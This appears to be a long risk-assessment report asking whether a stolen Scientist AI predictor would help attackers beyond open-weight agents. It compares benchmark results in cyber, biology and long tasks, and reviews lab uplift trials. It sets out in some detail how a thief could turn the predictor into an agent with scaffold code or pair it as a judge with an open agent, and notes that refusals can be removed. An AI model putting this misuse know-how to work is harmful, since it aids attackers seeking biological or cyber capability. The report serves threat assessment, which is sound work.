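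For the same reason, AISI's estimate of four to seven months is not a reliable guide to the lag in biology or forecasting. Kimi K3 scored close to leading closed models on popular benchmarks in July, but The Decoder reported that it was far behind them in an independent British test of cyber skills and also lagged in mathematics. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained the model partly on the outputs of a more capable one (distillation), which could raise benchmark scores without producing the same ability elsewhere. Whatever the cause, such uneven results rule out a single lag for all skills. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months.

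Some gaps are deliberate. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. According to the company, the released model solves 81% of the problems in one of its internal cyber tests, and a version without these restrictions solves 90.5%. Unlike a trained refusal, this limit would remain if a user removed the model's refusals, because the model never learned some of the material. Casper and colleagues report that filtering a whole field of science or engineering out of the training data seems to produce more durable safeguards, while filtering out niche scientific topics or material on simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, does not. They add that results vary, and that one attempt at filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss.

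Even a model several months behind the frontier can do real damage. In tests that Epoch AI reported on 29 October, its researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. A stolen predictor would have to improve on this result to add much to this kind of cyber misuse.

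### Scientific knowledge

There is less evidence on biology and other sciences, and many of the usual tests no longer distinguish between the models. The three open models and the three closed ones all scored between 78.9% and 81.9% on BioMysteryBench and above 91% on GPQA-Diamond. The open models therefore have a great deal of textbook science knowledge, but scores this close can't show which models have more knowledge beyond that.

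The difference reappears on harder tests. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions from many fields. On its "Diamond" version, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 39.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.8%. On the full exam without tools, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 51.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.8%. With tools, Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Claude Opus 5.5, 70.0% to 67.7%.

OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* reports the same pattern for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The model scored 36.8 without tools, far below the closed Claude Opus 5's 56.3, but with tools it scored 63.9 to Claude's 63.6. Moonshot's comparison gives an October version of the DeepSeek model 42.6 without tools and 58.8 with them, so the exact scores depend on the version and set-up. In both comparisons, tools raise the open model's score much more than the closed model's.

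OhmyNews concludes that the American models still have more knowledge and reason better without tools, but that the gap almost vanishes once an agent can search and run code. If an open agent can look up a fact, a stolen predictor that has already learned it would add little. The predictor's knowledge would be more useful for questions whose answers nobody has published, and exam questions with known answers are weak evidence of how well an agent handles those. None of these tests shows whether an open agent could help someone find out why a laboratory experiment failed.

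Terminal-Bench-Science is a partial exception, because tools did not close the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 38.1% and GPT-6 Astra 68.1%, even though the agents could use a computer. Open agents therefore seem to have more trouble carrying out scientific work than answering questions about it. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the benchmark was still at version 0.1 and the result comes from one comparison published by a competitor.

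### Long tasks and the time horizon

An agent that knows the science may still fail to finish a long job without help. The usual measure of this is the time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, times people on many tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes:

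p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t. The 50% horizon is h, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. An attacker who gets only one try would care more about the 80% horizon than the 50% one.

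*How far behind are open models* mentions METR among the organisations that choose their hosting companies carefully when they test open models. A horizon applies only to the model and scaffold that the evaluators tested, so a closed model's figure does not transfer to an open model with similar benchmark scores. In AISI's tests, for example, GLM-5.2 matched a February model on short cyber tasks but only a November model on long ones, so giving it the February model's horizon would probably have overrated it.

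Long tasks are harder partly because errors accumulate. OhmyNews gives the example of an agent that needs twenty steps and gets each one wrong 15% of the time. If a single error ruins the task, the chance of success is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. Cutting the error rate to 5% raises that chance to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real agents can notice some of their mistakes and try again, so the calculation underestimates their chance of success, but it shows why small gains in reliability make a large difference to autonomy.

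The best independent evidence of how Kimi K3.1 Pro handles long tasks comes from Agent Arena, a ranking by the organisation behind Arena. It is based on real sessions in which people gave agents long jobs. Signs of how well each job went include whether the user confirmed that the task was done, complained or had to correct the agent, and whether the agent's commands failed. The site assigns models partly at random, so it can estimate how much better each model does than the average one. IT之家 reports that over more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 5.1% better than average, up from 0.9% for Kimi K3. It ranked first among open models and thirteenth overall.

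Much of that improvement came from more reliable use of the command line, where Kimi K3 had been 4.5% worse than average and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 7.9% better. On tasks that users confirmed as complete, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3.9% better than average, only fourth among open models. These percentages compare models with one another. They can't be converted into a time horizon, because that requires knowing what share of tasks an agent completes and how that share falls as tasks get longer.

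Developers have also demonstrated much longer runs. According to 吕's article, Alibaba's team showed Qwen3.8-Max programming by itself for about sixteen days and running a simulated online shop over more than 2,000 exchanges. A demonstration chosen by the developer shows that such a run is possible, but not how often one succeeds. The article also reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of coding agents, rose from 12.8 in the preview to 62.7 in the official version of August 2026. Tencent, which released an open preview of its Hy4 model in August, acknowledges that gaps remain in long coding tasks and research-level mathematics.

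### What it costs to run an open agent

The largest open models are free to download but expensive to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes in the usual 16-bit format, at two bytes each. Storing them less precisely, at half a byte each, reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, still far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. The model is a "mixture of experts", divided into many smaller networks of which only a few run at each step, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This reduces calculation, but the whole model still has to be in memory or quickly available.

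Smaller models need less hardware. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, and Mistral's examples run it on eight graphics processors. Meta says Muse Spark Open can run on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, which would take up about 0.4 terabytes if each were stored in half a byte. A group with a modest budget could also wait for smaller models to improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards were a year or less behind the best AI systems.

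People who do not want to buy hardware can pay a company to run the model. In July, when Kimi K3 was new, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared the average cost of a task on its index.

| Model | Weights | Cost per task, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | $0.04 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $0.32 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $1.80 |

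So the strongest open model cost nearly as much as one of the leading closed ones, and the large savings came with weaker models. A user could run 45 tasks with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.8, which helps when it is easy to tell which attempt worked. Moonshot later cut its price, and Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $10 per million output tokens. A long session that reads five million tokens and writes half a million would cost about $15.

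These prices are for using the model through a company's service, so they exclude the equipment and staff a group would need to run it privately. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, co-wrote that framework and has an interest in the conclusion, but the memory figures support it. Running and retraining a stolen predictor of similar size would take the same resources. A group that could afford to do so could probably also afford to run the best open agent, so even without the predictor it would have close to the best capabilities openly available.

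### Depth, calibration and autonomy

Calibration is the ability with the least evidence. The closest results for the newest open models are tests of hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact. In Moonshot's internal test without tools, where lower is better, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 5.4, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.8 and GLM-5.3 scored 14.8. Tencent reports that Hy4's hallucination rate fell from 15.76% in the preview to 5.45%. These tests count errors but don't measure the model's confidence. Two agents that are each wrong on about 5% of their claims would get the same hallucination score, even if one was calibrated because it gave every claim a 95% chance of being true and the other was overconfident because it called every claim certain.

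| Ability | Where open agents have results | What those results leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Domain depth | Close to closed models on standard science questions and on expert questions with tools; well behind on the hardest questions and on scientific work at the command line (November 2026, largely Moonshot's figures) | Whether they can troubleshoot experiments or judge untested cases |
| Calibration | Developers' own hallucination rates for Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Hy4 | Whether their stated probabilities match frequencies, especially on questions an attacker would ask |
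| Autonomy | GLM-5.2 about seven months behind on long cyber tasks (AISI, July 2026); Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open models in real long sessions (Agent Arena, November 2026) | The time horizon of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and how often the newest open agents complete work lasting days or weeks |

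## Could the predictor act as well as an open agent?

On long, open-ended tasks, a predictor from LawZero's long-term track that had been turned into an agent would probably perform worse than the best open agents, whose developers trained them to plan, use tools and keep working through long jobs. The predictor would lack that training, but a thief could still make it act by asking what each possible action would lead to and choosing based on its answers. The thief would probably do better to let an open agent act and have the predictor judge its proposals. There has been no direct test, so these judgements rest on experiments with related models.

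### From prediction to action

In theory the conversion is simple. Something proposes a set of possible actions, A. For each action a, the scaffold asks the predictor for the probability of G, the statement that the goal has been reached by a certain time, given c, the record of everything that has happened so far. The scaffold then carries out the action with the highest estimate:

a* = the action a in A that maximises Q(G | c, a)

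It adds a* and its result to c, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose the goal is to get a failed web server running by noon, and the options are to restart it, restore a backup or replace a disk. If Q estimates their chances of success at 30%, 55% and 40%, the scaffold restores the backup. If the server still fails, the scaffold includes that result in the next query, and Q might raise its estimate for replacing the disk to 70%. The goal is in G, which the user wrote, and Q never has a preference about the server.

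The scaffold needs predictions of what an action would cause, which can differ from what usually accompanies that action. Patients in intensive care die more often than other patients because they are more seriously ill, so a predictor that treated intensive care as an ordinary observed fact might rate it as harmful. The 2025 design is meant to avoid this by learning causal theories that can be used to answer hypothetical questions. No one knows how well a trained Predictor would do this.

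In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues note that feeding Q's outputs and new observations back into the next query would turn it into an agent. They also mention a variant in which a system repeatedly asks what an agent would do to reach a goal, and then does it. This variant would probably be limited by the skill of the agents Q had learned about. In 2026 they added that any agency should come from scaffold code that people can inspect. The 2025 paper also suggests a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails in place, as a starting point for building safer agents.

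A group could also train the predictor to act by rewarding it for success at tasks, as developers do with ordinary agents. This would change the weights as well as the software around them, and take more data, computing power and skill than writing a scaffold.

### A chess network that only predicts

One critic of the 2025 paper has argued that turning a predictor into an agent is little more than relabelling its outputs. Bengio and colleagues had contrasted a chess-playing AI, which is goal-directed, with a classifier, which is not. The critic replied that anyone could train a model to classify chess moves by quality, and that it would become a player as soon as people called its outputs moves.

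Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) had already built something very close to this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million chess games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. The network never played a game during training and received no reward for winning.

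To make the network play chess, a program lists the legal moves in the current position, about 30 on average, uses the network to rate each one and plays the highest-rated move. Unlike Stockfish, the program does not search through possible replies. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, most of which started from positions that were not in the network's training data.

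This largely supports the critic. The network used the same weights to rate moves and to beat grandmasters, and one line of code that picks the highest-rated move made it play to win. A predictor that has no goals can therefore still produce strong goal-directed play.

Even in chess, though, picking the move with the highest estimate was not quite enough. The network's input is only the current position, so it cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added code that checks for this and resets the move's estimate to 50%. In positions that were already won, several moves would all get estimates near 100%, and the program would switch between different ways of winning without completing any of them. Sometimes it drew or even lost. So when the five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program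 played the move chosen by Stockfish, an engine that plans ahead.

Q could have the same problem, because several routes to a goal might look equally promising and it would have no record of which one it had started. A scaffold could partly solve this by including the current plan in each query.

The program's rating was only 2299 against other chess programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. People often resign in lost positions, but other programs play on, which exposes this program's difficulty finishing games. Programs may also punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, and ratings earned against people and against programs may not be comparable.

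### Why chess is the easy case

Q cannot suggest what to check, because it only judges statements that someone or something else has already written. In chess, a short program can list the options, since the rules determine every legal move. Someone trying to find out why a laboratory experiment failed has no such list. There are countless things to check, and the useful one may be something nobody there has thought of.

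Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem in their plans for science. They want Scientist AI to help choose experiments, but say that listing every possible experiment is impractical. They therefore propose training a separate generator to suggest experiments, favouring those likely to reveal the most about which theory is right. Those experiments would not always advance a thief's goal. The Explainer proposes statements that help Q estimate a probability. A thief might adapt it to propose actions, but there is no evidence of how good those actions would be.

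Whole plans are even harder to list than single actions. With 30 options at each of ten steps, there are 30¹⁰ possible plans, or about 590 trillion. The chess program avoids listing them by considering one move at a time, which works because the estimate for each move already reflects what is likely to follow. Much of the planning took place before the network played its first game, when Stockfish searched ahead to produce those estimates. Producing them one after another would have taken about 8,864 days. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes this training as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a later network that also learned from Stockfish.

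No engine can grade billions of laboratory protocols or business plans in this way. Q would have to learn from records of what people did and what happened next, and no such records exist for plans nobody has tried.

Listing the possible actions can help a language model complete tasks. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. When the prompt listed the actions possible at each step, the model completed 11.48% of attempts. When the prompt gave only the format for actions, it completed 0.02%, and 98% of its steps led to no valid action. The simulation's rigid commands probably caused part of the difficulty, and the model has only 7 billion parameters, so the latest open agents would probably do much better. Still, the same model with the same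 knowledge went from some success to almost none when it had to come up with the actions itself.

### Does learning to act make a model predict worse?

A thief might try to solve the problem of proposals by training the predictor to act, but this could damage the accuracy that made it worth stealing. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give responses that people prefer. It measured how much probability each model gave to the actual next words in nine collections of text. The trained versions of Llama 2 and OLMo consistently did worse than the originals, even on chat transcripts similar to those they had learned to produce. Further training on the same kinds of text did not restore their accuracy.

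Li and colleagues think the cause is that an agent must be able to rely on its own future behaviour. Writing a long answer or carrying out a plan is easier when the agent knows roughly what comes later, so training concentrates probability on a few continuations. When they collected 100 answers to the same prompt from a trained model, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60 of them on average. A predictor instead has to keep all the uncertainty that the evidence leaves open. Li and colleagues argue that a model of fixed size must therefore trade one ability against the other, though they do not prove it.

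The experiment tested models that are now old and measured their predictions of words, whereas Q estimates whether statements are true. A thief could also avoid the problem by keeping one copy of the predictor unchanged to make estimates and training a second copy to act. This would need extra hardware, and the second copy would have to become a better agent than one the thief could download for free.

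*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) suggests that a model that predicts well has a head start in learning to act. In this method, a model first learns to predict what it will observe after each action, then trains on task success. Che and colleagues report that the prediction stage alone raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%.

Che and colleagues checked whether the improvement came from better predictions. They trained some copies of the model on the true next observations and others on real observations taken from the wrong moments. They gave a third group rewards decided by a coin flip. All figures in the table are percentages.

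| Training | Correct predictions | Success with a list of actions | Success without a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75 | 11.48 | 0.02 |
| True next observations | 57.00 | 37.30 | 8.95 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25 | 34.55 | 14.52 |
| Random rewards | 52.75 | 30.41 | 14.34 |

When the model chose from a list of possible actions, training on the wrong observations produced about nine-tenths of the gain in success that training on true observations did, even though it made the model much worse at prediction. Training on coin flips produced almost three-quarters of the gain. All the trained copies became more likely to compare possible actions and less likely to get stuck in loops, which seems to explain much of the improvement. Accurate predictions gave a modest extra benefit when the model chose from a list, as in chess. Without a list, the copy trained on true observations did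 worst of the three.

Other experiments suggest that prediction contributes more to performance. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training a model to predict the results of its actions raised its prediction accuracy on command-line tasks from 69.9% to 78.3%, and attributes gains in task performance to this improvement. In one example, the trained model correctly predicted that a planned change to a mail server would not work and fixed a different setting instead. The untrained version predicted wrongly and ran out of time. Che and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gupta and colleagues (2025) in which models that represented a Rubik's cube more accurately gained more from later training.

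These results count against a strict trade-off, because the same training can improve both abilities. But *Qwen-AgentWorld* compares one model before and after training, so it cannot separate the effect of better predictions from the other effects that Che and colleagues found. The safest conclusion about a stolen predictor is that its accuracy would help it choose between good options but would not give it the habits of an experienced agent. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) similarly argues on theoretical grounds that a weather simulator can model the world well without being able to plan, and that acting well also takes exploration, search and a properly specified goal.

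### Small errors and large costs on long tasks

Weak habits matter more as tasks get longer, because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That probability rises to about 50% at 99.3% per step and about 90% at 99.9%.

An agent that was 99% reliable at each step and repaired half its errors would complete the 100 steps about 61% of the time. Developers can teach agents to correct errors by having them attempt long tasks and rewarding success, so that they practise recovering when something goes wrong. Training a predictor only on a fixed dataset would expose it to descriptions of recoveries but give it no practice at them.

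Li and colleagues argue that models trained only to predict text are especially vulnerable to accumulating errors. Such a model continues with whatever text is likely, and after a mistake the likely text may contain more mistakes. Q is less vulnerable to this because it estimates whether statements are true and its scaffold picks the actions. But if a text model without training as an agent proposed those actions, the problem could return.

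Without suitable training, a small model that Che and colleagues tested on websites often got stuck in loops. It spent 57% of its steps repeating earlier ones, and 43% of its attempts ended because it reached the limit on repeated actions. A scaffold could detect and stop such loops, but the model would still have to choose a better action to try next.

Every step also takes computing power. Suppose that a task has 100 steps, that the scaffold considers 20 possible actions at each, and that Q averages over 50 sets of statements from the Explainer to judge each action. The task then requires

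100 × 20 × 50 = 100,000 evaluations

An open agent might need only about 100 responses, one per step, although each would be longer than a single evaluation. If each evaluation read 5,000 tokens at Kimi K3.1 Pro's input price of $2 per million tokens, the evaluations would cost about $1,000, compared with around $15 for a long session with Kimi itself. The group could reduce the cost by reusing calculations for unchanged parts of the input, or by using the Explainer only for difficult decisions. If Q answered in a single pass each time, it would need only 2,000 evaluations, which would cost about $20 at the same price. But Bengio and colleagues expect these quick answers to be less reliable on unfamiliar questions, and an attacker's questions may well be unfamiliar.

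A well-funded group could afford $1,000 for an important task. Time might be a bigger obstacle, because 100,000 evaluations at one per second would take almost 28 hours. The group would need to run many at once.

### Letting an open agent act and the predictor judge

A paired system avoids many of these problems. The open agent proposes actions, operates the tools and recovers from errors, while the predictor only has to evaluate the proposals. In 2024, Li and colleagues suggested a similar system that would use one model to act and another to estimate what might happen.

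Researchers have since built several systems along these lines, with ordinary language models as the judges. In *Social World Models* (2025), one model predicts how other people might react to a proposed action, and another revises the action. The system looks only one step ahead, to save computing power and stop errors from building up. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) describes a system that predicts the results of several candidate actions and weighs them before choosing one. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a model predicts the outcomes of proposed AI experiments, so fewer of them need to be run.

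*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent in which a language model chooses the actions and a separate model estimates how likely various hidden facts are. If an estimate was uncertain, the agent could gather more information before acting. Q would suit the second role particularly well because its main function is to estimate such probabilities, so it would need less adaptation for this than for planning.

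All these systems can run on open models, so a group does not need to steal anything to give its agent a judge. The agent could judge its own proposals, or a second open model could judge them. Stealing the predictor therefore helps only to the extent that it judges better than the best open model. Bengio and colleagues, who propose Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems, require it to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. A thief would want the same, because a less capable judge could reject the agent's best ideas.

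A good judge could be very valuable in principle. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right, the judge catches nine out of ten errors before they do harm, and the agent can replace each rejected action with a correct one. Reliability per step then rises to 99.9%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Che and colleagues let the small Qwen model attempt each task 64 times and counted the tasks it completed at least once, which gives an idea of how much a judge could add in practice. For the website tasks, they used a version of the model that can read images.

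| Tasks | Average success in one attempt | Tasks completed at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, with a list of actions | 11.48% | 56.20% |
| ALFWorld, without a list | 0.02% | 1.09% |
| ScienceWorld, simulated science tasks | 0.73% | 9.50% |
| VisualWebArena, tasks on websites | 11.48% | 34.83% |

Choosing at random among 64 complete attempts would give the first success figure, and a perfect judge that picked the best one would raise it to the second. On ALFWorld with a list, a perfect judge could add almost 45 percentage points. Without the list it could add only about one, because the agent almost never produced a successful attempt to choose. A judge that intervened at each step could do better by steering the agent away from mistakes. Even so, the predictor would probably add most to an agent that often produces good ideas but cannot pick them out.

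Chess is the clearest case of a large gain. The open engine Leela Chess Zero has a network that both suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, a player that only followed the network's suggestions had a rating of 2292. The full system, which also used the estimates and searched ahead, reached 2858. Under the Elo formula, the full system would score about 96% against the simpler player. But its search uses the exact rules of chess to work out the position after each move, and a predictor working on real-world plans would have no such rules.

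Language-model agents may fail to benefit even from exact predictions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on games, navigation and robot tasks. The models could try out an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it for real. Except for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, most models did worse on average with the copy than without it, by up to 5%. Some models used the copy in fewer than 1% of cases. When models did use it, they often misread the result or failed to apply it to their next decision.

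Better predictions would not have helped these agents, because the ones they had were already accurate. However, the agents mostly decided for themselves when to simulate and how to use the result. A scaffold could make both decisions for them by automatically sending every proposal to the predictor and picking the highest score. The tested models were also older than today's open agents, and the GPT-5 family was an exception, which suggests that more capable agents may make better use of predictions.

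An automatic choice still fails when the predictor lacks important information. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested this kind of choice in Diplomacy, a board game in which all players give their orders at the same time. An agent proposed several sets of orders, a language model predicted the board after each, and the agent chose the best. This helped mainly when the model's input included what the other players were about to do. Without that information, the predictions gave the agent almost no advantage and overstated how well its plans would work. A misuse attempt can also depend on what other people do, which an attacker cannot know in advance. A defender may notice an intrusion, or a supplier may refuse an order. A well-calibrated predictor's estimates would reflect this uncertainty but could not remove it.

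The gain from pairing would therefore vary with the task. An agent looking for a flaw in a program can often run the program, which costs less and is more accurate than a prediction. The predictor would be more useful where a trial takes weeks, uses up scarce materials or cannot be undone. Such tasks often involve few decisions, and a person could put the main ones to the predictor by hand. The conversion uplift would then be small, even if the theft uplift was large. But a task with 100 steps and 20 options at each would involve 2,000 questions, which would take a person more than 33 hours at one a minute. Automating the judge would add most in long tasks where trials have these drawbacks and the agent already proposes good actions.

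## Would deeper scientific knowledge help an attacker?

A predictor can improve an open agent's plans only where it has deeper knowledge of the subject than the agent does. In science this depends on domain depth, which is how far a model's knowledge goes beyond published facts. For example, a chemist can look up the right temperature for a reaction, which is a published fact. Knowing that the reaction may fail when the glassware is slightly damp is troubleshooting knowledge, which chemists learn by experience and rarely write down. Using a new catalyst is an untested case, so without an experiment the chemist can only infer from existing evidence whether the reaction would work.

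Open agents can already find most published facts, and open models score above human experts on several troubleshooting tests. A strong predictor would therefore probably add the most in untested cases, but nobody has measured how much it would add. Most of the evidence comes from biology, which AI companies and governments consider one of the most important areas of risk.

### Published facts

An agent that can search would gain little from a predictor that had only memorised more facts. Even without tools, open models contain a lot of relevant chemistry. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for the company's open-weight model, Beam, and other open models on 408 multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to chemical weapons. The scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, where random guessing would give 25%. The models could not search or reason first, because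 the test only checked which answer letter each model rated most probable. An agent that could do both would presumably score higher. The questions leave out anything too sensitive to publish, so a high score does not show that a model could help someone make a weapon.

A predictor might still help by separating true claims from false ones. Published results often conflict, and Scientist AI is meant to estimate how likely each paper's claims are to be true. If that worked, a group would waste less time on methods that nobody else could get to work. But an open agent can compare sources too, so the theft would help only to the extent that the predictor judged claims more accurately than the agent.

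### Troubleshooting knowledge

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, has written four tests of expert knowledge in biology. Three concern practical laboratory work. Each question in these three lists several statements about a problem, and a model gets credit only if it selects exactly the true ones. Six statements allow 64 possible selections, so guessing rarely works. The fourth test asks for written answers to questions that require knowledge only a handful of specialists have.

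Reflection AI ran all four tests on thirteen open models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives scores for a leading closed model from June 2026. SecureBio had also tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April. The table shows percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Human experts | Best open model | GPT-5.5 (closed) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 21.1 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) | 52.0 | about 54 |
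| Molecular biology | 33 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) | 56.2 | about 60 |
| Work with dangerous pathogens | 31 | 61.0 (Beam) | 64.7 | – |
| Rare expert knowledge | 14 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) | 53.2 | 68 |

The best open models score roughly as well as the closed ones on practical laboratory questions, and far above the experts, who mostly answered questions in their own fields. The virology scores are not fully comparable, because the open models answered only the questions without images. But GPT-5.6 Sol leads the best open model by 20 points on rare expert knowledge. Some of that gap may come from the grading, since Reflection AI used a jury of three open models to mark the answers. The test has only 96 questions, but the large gap suggests that open models still lack some of the deepest knowledge.

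Scores between 50% and 60% may leave a predictor less room to improve than it appears, because a model that judged each of six statements correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the questions fully right. At 95% per statement, it would get 74%. Scientist AI's Predictor, Q, is designed to judge single statements, so it might do well on these tests, and a small improvement in its judgement would raise its score a lot. The practical benefit could be smaller, because someone with a failed experiment usually needs the main cause, not a perfect list of true statements.

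It is also unclear where a predictor would get its troubleshooting knowledge. Training data cannot contain what nobody recorded, so something else would have to suggest damp glassware before Q could work out from the chemistry that it was a likely cause.

Older tests suggest that finding an explanation is harder than recognising one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a test of 108 questions based on published laboratory instructions with serious errors added. Each question gave the failed result and asked how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs had a median score of 42%, and every model scored lower. Yet all the models beat the average human score of 40% on a separate set of virology questions.

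In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could close the gap by giving OpenAI's open model gpt-oss further training in biology, including practice at finding errors in laboratory instructions. The model still fell short of the experts at that task. Newer open models may well have passed the experts since. If they haven't, the agent in a paired system might never propose the right explanation for the predictor to judge.

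### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

None of these tests shows whether a person with a model's help can do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together represent a complex workflow in virology. A random 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with a goal for each task but no instructions.

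The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The models did seem to help with some of the work. 68.8% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models also got further on average, and more of them completed the step in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

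In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to models made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the ratio was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). If the true success rate with only the internet was 6.6%, models would raise it to about 8.7% (4.5% to 15.5%). That is a gain of about 2 percentage points, but the interval runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 9.

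The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices three times as likely to succeed at this kind of task, but it is weak evidence against smaller effects. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them to complete the core sequence. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

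The models in the trial already had high scores on troubleshooting tests. *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills* reports that on SecureBio's virology test, expert virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, scored 43.8%. Novices who could use a model that outscored experts still got no clear benefit in completing the workflow, so a newer model scoring ten points higher on the same test would not show that a new trial would turn out differently.

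Other changes since 2025 could matter more. Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested the wrong materials for one task. People with models made their first requests for materials sooner, but were about as likely to request the right ones as people without. An agent that checked its suggestions with specialised software might avoid many of these errors, and a predictor might reject more of the wrong suggestions. People are also more used to working with AI now. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate or a guide to models with additional tools.

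The trial compared models against internet search, so even a large effect in a similar new trial would not show what a predictor added to open agents.

Reflection AI ran a smaller trial with newer models. It gave 20 people with no scientific education five hours to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus, with help only from a model. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert graded the plans and gave 17 of the 20 a zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

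Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The many zeros support this, but the trial had no group without AI, so it could not measure uplift. Refusals may also have held some people back, since Beam refused 62.9% of requests related to catastrophic biological harm in a separate test. A determined group would remove those refusals. The one high score is another reason for caution, because an attack may need only one capable person, and an average over ten people is weak evidence of how often such a person appears.

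### Untested cases

A deep predictor is most useful for questions that nobody has answered. The 2025 design for Scientist AI divides the work between a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. This division could reduce the data needed, because the data would only have to identify the right theory, and the system could then use computing power to work out what follows from it. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, but a network that learned to play from examples needed billions of them.

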